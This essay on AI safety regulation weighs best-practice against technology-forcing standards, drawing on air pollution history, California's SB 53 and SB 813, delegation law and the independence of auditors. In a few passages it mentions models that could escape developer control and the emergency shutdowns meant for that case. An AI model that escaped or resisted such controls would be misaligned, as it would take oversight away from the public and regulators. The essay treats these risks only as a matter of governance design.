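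Governments can combine these methods, for example by indexing the number, setting a date to reconsider the quantity, and keeping interim rules for emergencies. They can also apply a new threshold only to training runs that start at least three months after its publication, which would protect the company in the example from a surprise in the last month. At the four-month rate, the length of tasks that models can do would grow 1.7 times during those three months. That delay is reasonable if it lets companies plan a change in paperwork, but probably not if someone is already using an uncovered model to attack hospitals.

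## Whether best-practice requirements improve safety or hold it in place

Supporters of best-practice requirements expect the standard to rise as leading developers improve. Critics suspect that requiring developers to match current practice gives nobody a reason to go beyond it, in which case even revising the standard every year could achieve little. Most of the evidence comes from American air pollution rules, because researchers can compare decades of patents and plant records with the law in force at the time.

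### Following technology and forcing it

In the 1960s, California required exhaust controls on new cars only after companies had shown that their devices could reach a set emission level at a reasonable cost. Carmakers could therefore delay the requirement by not producing a device, and they said they would need until the 1967 models. In 1964 the state approved four devices made by other companies, and the carmakers soon announced that they could fit their own equipment to the 1966 models.

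In the Clean Air Act of 1970, Congress instead set limits that no existing technology could meet and left companies to work out how to comply, according to Equitable Growth (2016), a think tank. Economists call such rules "technology-forcing".

The floor for seven AI developers described earlier follows technology, because the weaker developers only have to match results that others have achieved. If the best developer blocks 99% of dangerous requests, a rule requiring 99.5% would force technology to advance. A rule that follows technology rarely requires the impossible, but it can only spread improvements that someone has already made. A rule that forces technology may lead developers to make new improvements, or it may set a deadline that nobody can meet.

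### The 1970 limits on car exhaust

The 1970 law required carmakers to cut three pollutants by 90% within about five years. The dates in the table come from Lee, Hounshell and Veloso (2007), in *Innovation and Technology Policy*.

| Pollutant | Limit (grams per mile) | Original deadline | When the limit took effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrocarbons | 0.41 | 1975 | 1980 |
| Carbon monoxide | 3.4 | 1975 | 1981 |
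| Nitrogen oxides | 0.4 | 1976 | 1994, after a limit of 1.0 from 1981 |

Carmakers fought the limits from the start. The law let the EPA suspend them for one year if the companies could not comply. Five manufacturers asked for a suspension, and EPA's *Decision of the Administrator* (1973) granted the extra year and set weaker interim limits. Even those were strict enough that most new American cars in 1975 had a catalytic converter, which passes exhaust over metals such as platinum to turn hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide into water and carbon dioxide. A later version, whose core technology was developed by catalyst manufacturers rather than carmakers, also dealt with nitrogen oxides.

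*Experiments in technology forcing* (Gerard and Lave, 2007) compares these limits with a 1969 federal mandate for airbags. The government wanted automatic crash protection for front seats by July 1973 and for all seats a year later. The industry had introduced both airbags and catalytic converters by 1975, but airbags did not become compulsory in all new cars until the 1998 models.

Gerard and Lave attribute the difference to how the government carried out the two mandates. The highway safety agency could postpone its rule, so carmakers had good reason to keep asking for delays. The EPA could delay the exhaust limits by only one year, and a longer delay took an act of Congress, so carmakers had to take those limits more seriously.

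Lee and colleagues object that it is hard to tell from the first working version of a device how much development remains, especially when carmakers and their suppliers have to do that work together. If airbags were harder to perfect, they might have arrived late under any agency, and two cases are too few to show whether the agency or the technology caused the delay.

The exhaust limits were delayed by at least five years but still led to far cleaner cars. They also required a regulator that could judge whether carmakers really needed more time. Vinsel's *Establishing the State of the Art* examines the technical assessments and hearings the EPA held between 1972 and 1975 to decide this. An AI regulator that set a forcing standard would need similar expertise.

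### What inventors did for power plants

A scrubber removes sulphur dioxide from a power plant's exhaust. For *Regulation as the Mother of Innovation*, Taylor, Rubin and Hounshell (2005) asked a US patent examiner which categories he searched for scrubber inventions, and found 2,681 relevant patents issued between 1887 and 1997. They compared the number filed each year with changes in the law and in public research spending.

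Before 1970, inventors filed at most four of these patents a year, although the government was already funding research. After Congress introduced national standards in 1970, they never filed fewer than 76 a year. Legislation explained 39% of the variation from year to year, while public research spending explained 4%. Companies also responded to proposed laws, including some that never passed. Filings peaked in 1988, when Congress was considering stricter limits that it didn't adopt until 1990.

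These figures probably understate the contribution of public research. The government paid for a test facility in the 1970s that was crucial to the scrubbers now in use, and a patent count barely reflects that. The researchers also had to judge in which years inventors were likely to be responding to a law, but the jump after 1970 is too large for that choice to explain.

The rules also gave companies practice with scrubbers. The number of American scrubber suppliers rose from one to sixteen during the 1970s. As more plants installed scrubbers, existing systems became cheaper to run, and new ones became cheaper to build and more efficient, according to Taylor, Rubin and Hounshell (2004).

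Invention can make compliance cheaper without making the air cleaner. Popp (2001), in *Pollution Control Innovations and the Clean Air Act of 1990*, examined 180 scrubbers to see which kind of improvement each law had encouraged. Most coal plants built after September 1978 had to remove 90% of their sulphur dioxide. Among the scrubbers installed under this rule, 44% were designed to remove exactly 90% and only 17% to remove more. Nearly all the rest were at plants that burned coal clean enough to qualify for a lower requirement of 70%.

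In 1990 Congress replaced the 90% rule with a market in emission permits. From 1995 a plant needed a permit for each ton it emitted and could sell any it didn't use. Suppose a plant's coal would release 50,000 tons a year without a scrubber. If the scrubber removes 95% instead of 90%, the plant emits 2,500 fewer tons. At $100 a ton, roughly the price to which permits fell, the reduction is worth $250,000 a year to the plant, which would have gained nothing from it under the old rule. Of the scrubbers that entered service in the 1990s and were not subject to the old rule, 73% removed at least 95%.

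Popp also estimated how new patents affected scrubber performance. Patents from before 1990 lowered operating costs but had no measurable effect on how much sulphur dioxide scrubbers removed. Patents granted in a typical year of the 1990s raised removal by about 1.6%. He checked whether the older inventions had just been slow to spread, and still found that they had almost no effect on removal.

This is the best evidence that a requirement can hold performance in place, but it has two weaknesses. After 1990 many plants complied by switching to low-sulphur coal, so the plants that still bought scrubbers may have been those with the most to gain from highly effective ones. The 90% requirement also stayed the same until Congress repealed it, although it was based on the best demonstrated technology and the law called for a review every four years. Popp therefore shows what happens when a best-practice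 standard is not updated. Raising the requirement to 95% in the mid-1980s might have produced a different result.

His findings suggest that AI developers who must block 96% of dangerous requests will look for the cheapest way to reach that figure. The regulator could reward developers who exceed it, for example with less frequent audits or faster approval of updates. Tradable permits, like Top Runner-style averaging, would fail because attackers would pick the weakest model.

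### Rules that apply only to new plants

The 90% rule covered new plants but not most existing ones. Lawmakers often do this because equipment is cheaper to install during construction and because changing the rules for existing plants seems unfair. They also face more lobbying from existing companies than from prospective ones.

Stavins (2005), in *The Effects of Vintage-Differentiated Environmental Regulation*, explains how exemptions for existing machines can backfire. An owner normally replaces an old machine when its rising maintenance costs make a new one the better investment. A strict rule for new machines raises their price, so the owner keeps the old one longer.

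Suppose an old plant emits 10,000 tons a year and its owner is about to replace it with one that emits 4,000. A new rule limits the replacement to 1,000 tons, which makes it so expensive that the owner keeps the old plant for another 15 years. During that time, the old plant emits 90,000 tons more than the ordinary replacement would have. Once the owner builds the cleaner plant, it emits 3,000 tons a year less than the ordinary replacement, so it takes 30 years to make up the difference.

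Pollution rules seem to have kept old equipment in use to some extent. Taylor and colleagues report that demand for scrubbers was lower than expected after 1979 because power companies had an incentive to rely on their existing plants. In his review, Stavins concludes that studies confirm the rules delayed the replacement of old equipment and made cutting pollution more expensive. Only some studies find that the rules also slowed environmental progress.

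The problem is worst for long-lived things such as power plants and buildings. It should be milder for AI models, which developers replace much sooner. But if a law required stronger safeguards only for new models, a developer could keep selling last year's model, or improve it through updates too small to count as a new release. Models with published weights could stay in use indefinitely under the old rules. Applying a new standard to every model a company offers would close most of this gap, but it would not cover copies people have already downloaded.

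### When a leader hides an improvement

When a standard follows the best performers, a company's discovery can become a legal requirement for that company. Suppose developer A invents a filter that blocks 99.5% of dangerous requests but costs $10 million a year to run. If A shows that the filter works, the regulator may require all developers to use it. If competitors can copy it at the same cost, A ends up paying $10 million a year without gaining an advantage over them, so it would make more money by saying nothing about the filter.

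Economists call this the ratchet effect. Popp mentions it as a possible reason for companies not to develop better scrubbers, but he doesn't test it. The effect is hard to test because researchers can't easily count inventions that companies keep secret. In 1969 the US Justice Department accused the leading carmakers of having agreed since the 1950s not to compete in developing pollution controls. The companies settled without admitting the charge, so no court ruled on it.

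A company may also welcome a rule that costs it money if the rule costs its competitors more. Stavins gives this as one reason businesses support strict regulation. Suppose A's competitors lack its method and would each have to spend $40 million a year to match the filter. Some of them raise their prices, and A earns an extra $25 million from the customers it wins. After paying for its own filter, A is $15 million better off, so it has good reason to show the regulator what it can do.

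A will probably also publicise the filter if it already uses the filter for other reasons, such as satisfying business customers, because a legal requirement would then add nothing to its costs. The ratchet is therefore most likely to suppress improvements that a developer has found but would rather not pay for. A regulator shouldn't assume that the practices companies volunteer are the best they have, or that a leading company proposes its own practice as a standard purely for the public's benefit.

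Outsiders can weaken the ratchet effect, in which regulated companies hide improvements for fear of being required to adopt them. A company that makes catalysts gains when the law requires cleaner exhaust, so it has no reason to hide a better catalyst. Security firms, universities and companies that sell safeguards could similarly disclose better safety methods for AI, provided developers give them enough access to test those methods on the most capable models.

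The law can also reward the company that goes first. Stavins notes that the 1990 amendments to the Clean Air Act set a less strict nitrogen oxide standard for plants that adopted controls early. An AI law could excuse a developer from the next increase in the standard if the developer's own discovery made that increase possible. The exemption would slightly reduce the public's protection at that developer, but the higher standard would increase it at all the others.

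### The first year of SB 53

California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, holds large developers to frameworks they write themselves and sets no minimum level of protection. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* describes the law's purpose as producing evidence for future policy. Companies disclose the evidence behind the precautions they design, and government bodies check their claims. The report recommends that California improve its capacity to evaluate models and ensure that it gets enough information about serious incidents.

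Many developers had published similar safety policies before SB 53 took effect. All twelve policies in the December 2025 edition of *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* described safeguards for released models and a procedure for updating the policy. Nine gave conditions for halting a release, and eight for halting development. SB 53 had passed in September, so it may have influenced the latest revisions, but companies had started publishing such policies in 2023.

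The law has probably had more influence on the documents written since. In May 2026, on the day the Illinois House passed its bill, OpenAI released a Frontier Governance Framework designed to match the requirements of California, New York and Illinois (Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* (2026)). This shows that state laws affect what companies write, but a company can rewrite a document without changing how it trains or tests a model.

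ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depends on the press, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. In an early example, a watchdog group called the Midas Project accused OpenAI in February 2026 of releasing a coding model without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required. OpenAI denied it and said the safeguards were meant only for models that could also act on their own for long periods. Other developers could reasonably conclude that precise commitments are legally risky. SB 53 enforces commitments that companies write themselves, so it would make those commitments worse if developers responded by making them vaguer.

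SB 53's author, Scott Wiener, said that same month that it was too soon to judge whether the law worked (Broadband Breakfast (2026), *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'*). By November the state was proposing its own safety and security standards (Varona (2026), *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*). Officials evidently no longer thought disclosure was enough, though we can't infer from this how much good the disclosure did.

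### Anthropic drops its commitment to pause

Until February 2026, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy contained a self-imposed rule that was close to technology-forcing. If a model became dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards, Anthropic would stop developing more capable models until those safeguards were ready. Nobody had yet built the safeguards for the highest levels.

Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped this commitment. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The policy relies instead on regular risk reports and a published plan for improving safety.

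Anthropic argued that if one careful developer stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one could no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. It also said that governments had acted more slowly than it had hoped, and that a single company might not be able to provide the strongest safeguards alone.

The argument is plausible, but it is convenient for a company that makes money by releasing better models. It is an argument against one company pausing alone, so it wouldn't apply to a rule that bound every leading developer. Amodei's later call for the leading companies to slow down together is consistent with that.

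Gerard and Lave's explanation of the car rules fits this case well. Carmakers needed Congress to give them a long delay, but Anthropic could release itself from its commitment without a regulator's permission. SB 53 would not have prevented this, since it lets developers weaken their own frameworks.

The change also shows how a best-practice standard could weaken. A regulator that based its minimum on the leading companies' promises would have had one fewer promise to pause among them. A rule against lowering the minimum would have kept the old requirement in force, and Anthropic would have had to comply or persuade legislators to change it.

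### Why the AI evidence can't settle the question

Neither case has a comparison group. The state laws apply to any frontier developer whose models people in those states can use, which includes nearly all the leading ones. Developers outside the laws tend to be smaller or further behind, so a difference between the two groups might not be due to regulation. Comparing the leading developers before and after 2026 doesn't help much, because their models changed so much in the same months. In Anthropic's case, nobody knows whether the old policy would ever have led to a pause.

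Safety is also hard to measure. Suppose there are normally four serious incidents a year and a new law halves the risk. There might be two incidents the next year, but even if the law had no effect, there would be two or fewer in about one year in four by chance. If the law also makes companies report more incidents, the official count could rise while the real number falls.

Researchers could learn more by testing safeguards directly. A regulator might choose 12 kinds of safeguard, such as filters for biology requests or protection against theft of model weights, and set a basic minimum for all 12. It would then randomly assign four to stay at that minimum, four to follow the best developers' practice, and four to meet a target nobody has reached. Outside experts would use attack methods the developers hadn't seen and measure how many hours of work it takes to defeat each safeguard, at the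 start and again two years later.

The results might look like this:

| Rule for the safeguard | Hours to defeat it at the weakest developer | Hours to defeat it at the best developer |
|---|---|---|
| Stays at the minimum | From 5 to 8 | From 40 to 60 |
| Follows the best developers | From 5 to 35 | From 40 to 42 |
| Target that nobody has reached | From 5 to 30 | From 40 to 90 |

With these figures, a rule that follows the best developers would help the weakest developer a great deal but almost stop the best one from improving. If the best developer had improved from 40 to 60 hours under that rule too, the critics would be wrong about stagnation. Auditors could detect hidden improvements by confidentially recording which safeguards each developer had tested successfully but not used, and checking whether that list grew faster under the rule that follows the best developers.

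Because there are just twelve safeguards, and some are easier to improve than others, only large differences would be convincing. Developers might also move staff from one safeguard to another in response to the rules, which would exaggerate the differences. The regulator would have to keep the rules unchanged for two years, and it should be ready to end the experiment early if one of the safeguards left at the minimum proved dangerously weak.

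## Who should have the power to revise the rules

Suppose a law requires AI developers to pass an official test of their safeguards. In March 2028 a researcher publishes a trick that defeats most safeguards, and the test doesn't include it.

A legislature could amend the law, but an ordinary California bill passed that year would normally take effect in January 2029. A government agency could adopt a new test by rulemaking, probably within a year or two. A private standards body would send the problem to a committee of engineers, who might take even longer. An independent verifier, an outside body the government has approved to check developers, could try the trick on its clients' models the following week.

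| Who revises | Usual speed | Expertise | Legitimacy | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legislature | A year or more, unless a deadline forces it to act | Generalists who rely on advisers | Voters can remove its members | Leaves an outdated rule in place |
| Agency | Months to years, or days in an emergency | Specialist staff, if it can hire them | Comes from the statute, public comments and court review | Exceeds its powers, or gives in to industry or politicians |
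| Private standards body | Often years | Engineers from many companies | Rests on agreement among the participants | Deadlocks, or writes a standard that suits its largest members |
| Independent verifier | Days or weeks | Works directly with the models | Comes only from its government approval | Goes easy on the clients who pay it |

Different bodies are suited to making different decisions about the rules. Which companies a law covers is largely a political question, and a verifier that could exempt its own clients would have a conflict of interest. Which attacks to include in a test is mostly a technical question, and a legislature would answer it badly. It is harder to decide who should set the required level of protection, because that body must both weigh safety against cost and understand what is feasible.

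### Limits on delegation in Europe

A delegated act can't set or change the essential elements of an EU law. The Court of Justice explained what makes an element essential in a 2012 case about an earlier version of this procedure, which the Council had used to let guards on sea patrols search ships and detain people on board. The Court annulled the measure because granting such powers requires political choices that belong to the legislature, and because the powers can seriously interfere with fundamental rights.

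If a delegated act replaced the AI Act's compute threshold with one based on research spending, a newly covered company could argue that the Commission had made a political choice about whom to regulate.

Private standards bodies can't make EU law on their own. The Commission asks them for a standard, checks the result and publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. A company that follows this "harmonised" standard is presumed to comply with the law only once the reference is published. If the bodies fail to deliver an adequate standard for high-risk AI, the AI Act lets the Commission write common specifications itself.

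In 2016 the EU Court of Justice ruled that a harmonised standard is part of EU law and that judges can interpret it. The case began when the floors of a new youth centre in Dublin cracked because the stone beneath them contained pyrite, which can swell. After the ruling, the Commission checked standards more closely before publishing them, and industry groups complained of a backlog.

The ruling also raised the question of who may read the standards, since standards bodies earn money by selling copies. Two non-profit groups asked the Commission for four standards, mostly on toy safety, but the Commission refused in order to protect the copyright. In March 2024 the Court decided that the public interest in reading the law outweighed this objection. Free access helps small AI developers, but it may leave the standards bodies with less money for revisions.

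### Limits on delegation in the United States

The Institute for Law & AI's *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* compares two ways to define the models a law covers. A legislature can write the definition into the statute, which gives it more democratic legitimacy and makes it harder to challenge in court, or an agency can write it into a regulation, which is easier to update and can draw on specialist knowledge. Congress can also combine the two approaches by putting a broad definition in the statute and telling an agency to keep a detailed one current.

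The combination works best if Congress states the agency's power explicitly. Until 2024, federal courts had to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute, but the Supreme Court ended that rule in *Loper Bright*. Judges now decide for themselves what a statute means, and the agency's view counts only as far as it persuades them.

In 2010, for example, the Department of Energy decided that a "small electric motor" could have up to 3 horsepower. Manufacturers sued, arguing that anything above 1 horsepower was too powerful to be small. The court found the statute ambiguous and accepted the department's definition. Today, the department would probably have a harder time defending it.

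An AI law could lead to a similar dispute. An early version of California's SB 1047 covered any model likely to perform at least as well as one trained with more than 10^26 operations in 2024. Suppose Congress enacted that wording, and an agency announced in 2028 that better algorithms had made 5 × 10^24 operations enough to match that performance. A developer that had trained a model with 6 × 10^24 operations could argue that Congress never authorised the agency to set a number.

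Congress could prevent that argument by telling the agency to set and update the compute threshold. But a power limited to that threshold might not let the agency switch to capability tests if compute stopped being a useful measure. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* also warns that a very broad power gives unelected officials more control over which models to regulate and invites constitutional challenges.

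Under the US Constitution, Congress must give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow when it delegates power. The Supreme Court has struck down statutes for lacking one only twice, both times in 1935. In June 2025, it declined to tighten the test when it upheld a fund that subsidises telephone and internet service. A private company estimates how much money the fund needs, and the Court accepted this because a federal agency makes the final decision. A private body could presumably draft AI standards if a federal agency made the final decision on them.

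The Court also requires clear authorisation for agency decisions of vast economic or political significance, a rule it used against a climate regulation in 2022. An agency that halted frontier training under a general power to "promote AI safety" would be at serious risk of losing in court.

Rulemaking takes time even when nobody disputes a federal agency's power to make the rule. After considering public comments, the agency must normally wait at least 30 days between issuing the final rule and applying it. White House review can add several months for important rules. The agency can skip some of these steps for good cause, and Congress can shorten or remove them by statute.

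State courts apply their own rules on delegating power to state agencies. California courts generally allow it if the legislature settles the basic policy and gives the agency adequate guidance. The legislature could therefore let an agency revise the 10^26 threshold, but it removed such a power from SB 53 before passing the bill.

Federal agencies can adopt only a fixed edition of an outside standard, so they need another rulemaking to adopt each new edition, and they often put it off. The federal workplace rule for truck-mounted lifts still cited a 1969 standard half a century later.

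Congress has allowed a faster process for setting company accounting rules. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) recognises the rules of the private Financial Accounting Standards Board, including later changes, and can overrule the board. In March 2009 members of Congress pressed the board to relax a rule that made banks report losses when market prices fell, and the board relaxed it three weeks later. A private body can act quickly, but politicians can still put pressure on it.

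### Regulatory markets

Gillian Hadfield, a law professor, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, want to combine government's legitimacy with private expertise. In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), they propose that government set the outcomes it wants and license private regulators to work out how to achieve them. Each AI developer covered by the scheme would have to hire one of these regulators and follow its rules. The regulators would compete for clients, and government would withdraw the licence of any that failed to achieve the outcomes.

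Suppose the government decides that no more than 5 in 1,000 attacks on a model's safeguards may succeed. One private regulator makes its clients filter every request, and another makes its clients check customers' identities before answering advanced biology questions. A year later, government testers succeed in 3 of 1,000 attacks on the first regulator's clients and 12 of 1,000 on the second's. The second regulator must improve or lose its licence. The government doesn't have to know beforehand which method will work, and either regulator can change its method without a new law.

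The scheme depends on measurable outcomes. For the worst AI risks, government would have to judge the regulators largely by test results, so officials would still need to know whether the tests were any good.

Competition can also lower standards, since a developer may prefer the regulator with the weakest requirements. Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn found in 2011 that when a third credit rating agency gained market share, the two leading agencies gave more generous ratings that predicted default less accurately. Hadfield and Clark rely on government oversight to prevent this, so government needs much of the expertise that the market is supposed to supply.

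### SB 813 and AB 1405

California considered something close to a regulatory market in early drafts of SB 813, which appear with the enacted text in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). The Attorney General would have approved private organisations, for three years at a time, to certify AI models. If a certified model harmed someone, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim showed otherwise. This would have given developers a strong reason to seek certification, but it would also have made it harder for victims to win their cases.

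By July 2026 the bill instead proposed a state commission that would write minimum and advanced safety standards and review them at least once a year. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that seven commissioners couldn't have enough expertise in all the industries that use AI, whereas established standards bodies bring together thousands of specialists. The Chamber also complained that the bill didn't specify whether the commission had to follow the normal rulemaking procedure, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026).

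Legislators removed the commission and its standards from the bill on 24 August. The Business Software Alliance (2026), a trade group whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, welcomed the change but still opposed the bill.

The version that Governor Newsom signed on 9 September requires California's Government Operations Agency to publish criteria for approving "independent verification organizations" by 1 January 2028. Applicants propose their own tests and methods, and approved verifiers must report every year on their standards and any relevant changes to their funding. The agency must review its criteria "regularly", but the law sets no interval. Private bodies would devise the checks, as Hadfield and Clark suggest, but the state sets no outcome for them to achieve, and developers don't have to hire a verifier.

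A developer's main legal incentive to hire a verifier is that an audit might help it in court. If someone sues over harm from a model, an audit that followed a standard identified under the act is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. The Business Software Alliance points out that the act doesn't specify who identifies these standards or how. It also objects that a verifier needs no minimum experience, which the agency could fix by requiring experience in its criteria.

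The companion law, AB 1405, regulates auditors who check whether companies have the internal controls that state law requires. From 2029, anyone who sells or carries out such an audit in California must first register with the state. Auditors can't review their own earlier work and must keep their reports for at least ten years, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. An earlier draft would have barred auditors from taking a job with a client for a year after the audit. The final law only bars them from discussing a job with the client while the audit is under way, according to the official summary in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026).

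Nine days after signing the laws, Newsom ordered the agency to publish the verifier criteria by 1 May 2027 and open the auditor registry that year. An executive order was enough to bring the dates forward, but creating a duty to hire a verifier would require a new statute.

### California's November 2026 proposals

The Government Operations Agency recommended such a duty in its November review of the state's AI laws, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, on which Hadfield advised. The state would set baseline standards for safety, security and transparency. Licensed verifiers would turn these into specific tests and apply them throughout training, development and deployment. They would also give the state their unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*.

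Verifiers would therefore revise the tests, and the state would revise the standard. A verifier could add the newly published trick to its tests at once. If the tests then showed that most developers' safeguards had become too weak, the state could raise the standard. This might take months for an agency with rulemaking power, but if legislators wrote the standard into the statute, it would be as hard to change as the 10^26 threshold.

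The emergency shutdown power is for cases that can't wait for a revision. State officials could order a developer to shut down a model if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk that people would lose control of the model. The order would take effect immediately, and the developer could ask a court to suspend it. Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that works. If a model were dangerous only when connected to the internet, for example, they might just order the developer to disconnect it.

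Officials would have to lift the order once the danger had passed. After each emergency, the state's Office of Emergency Services would investigate and update its safety guidance. CalMatters reports that the power is meant for cases where the company refuses to act.

None of this is law yet. Legislators can introduce bills from 7 December, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on incident reporting and the shutdown power. Newsom presented the plan in Washington as "a template" for federal regulation, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom arrives in D.C. with an AI plan* (2026).

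### When developers choose and pay their checkers

Under SB 813, a developer can choose its verifier and pay it a market rate, but the payment can't depend on the result. This prevents the crudest kind of corruption, but the verifier still has an interest in being hired again. If a verifier earns $8 million a year from one developer, its managers know that a harsh report may send the developer to another verifier. Rif Saurous, who works at the evaluation group METR, told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies.

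Some of the best evidence on this problem comes from Gujarat, India, where factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Esther Duflo and three colleagues (2013) found that the auditors reported only 7% of plants exceeding the limit for particles in their exhaust, while independent measurements showed that 59% did.

For two years, the researchers changed the audit system at about half of 473 plants. They assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and repeated some of the auditors' measurements. In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accuracy. The auditors became about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied, and the plants cut their pollution.

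This is good evidence for changing how companies hire and pay their auditors. But the researchers made all the changes together, so we can't tell how much random assignment achieved by itself. Auditors are also easier to check when another team can measure the same chimney, while two honest teams may disagree about whether an AI model could escape its developer's control.

California's report recommends only that the state consider assigning verifiers. It would also add a surcharge to the fees developers pay verifiers, to fund public computing. A fund modelled on Gujarat's would instead collect money from all covered developers and pay verifiers a fixed fee.

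State assignment of verifiers has problems of its own. There are few qualified verifiers, and a newly assigned team might spend months learning how a developer's systems work. Officials could also send a hostile team to a company they dislike or a friendly one to a company they want to help. Choosing at random from a list of qualified verifiers would make such bias harder, and keeping each team at the same developer for two or three years would give it time to learn the systems.

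ARI's proposal for two verifiers, one chosen by the developer and one assigned by government, would keep some continuity and let officials compare the results. It would also cost more and require more experts, who are scarce.

Newsom's September order asked the experts to consider stationing verifiers inside developers' offices, according to Random Length News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI "Kill Switch"* (2026). On-site staff would see problems that a yearly visit misses, but spending every day with the people they were checking could make them less impartial. Rotating them between companies would reduce that risk.

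Companies may well resist assignment. In May 2010 the US Senate voted to have a board assign credit rating agencies to certain complex bonds. The final Dodd-Frank Act told the SEC to study the idea, but the SEC never adopted it.

### What early experience could show

California will soon provide some evidence on whether legislatures should keep the power to revise thresholds. If the Department of Technology's first report recommends changing the state's definitions and legislators vote on the change in 2027, the case for leaving the power with them will be stronger. If they ignore several such recommendations while testers keep finding dangerous models below the threshold, an agency should probably have the power. A year without changes wouldn't count against legislators if the department had found no reason to change the definitions.

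New York's new office is a small-scale test of the agency approach, because it can add reporting requirements but has no clear power over the thresholds. How quickly it responds to an incident and whether its rules survive in court would help show whether the approach works. If it relaxes rules quickly when companies ask but takes years to tighten them, that would suggest it is too close to the industry.

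Private standards bodies should be judged by whether they finish Europe's late standards for high-risk AI before the postponed duties begin in December 2027, and by how long the first revision takes. Outside experts should also check whether the standards require more than the largest companies already do.

Regulators could test the verifiers by having teams chosen by developers and teams assigned to them examine the same models. Suppose they examine 12 models, and the chosen teams find serious problems in two while the assigned teams find them in seven, of which government experts confirm six. That would be strong evidence against letting developers choose. If both groups find problems in the same six models, the state could keep letting developers choose, which is cheaper, and carry out occasional checks.

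Checking after each serious incident whether the verifier had warned about the weakness involved would be a better way to judge a verifier than counting the models that pass, because lenient verifiers also pass most models. The state should also publish how many applicants it rejects and how many licences it revokes. Whoever pays the fees, the scheme gives the public little protection if the state approves every applicant and keeps renewing the licence of a verifier that missed several obvious dangers.
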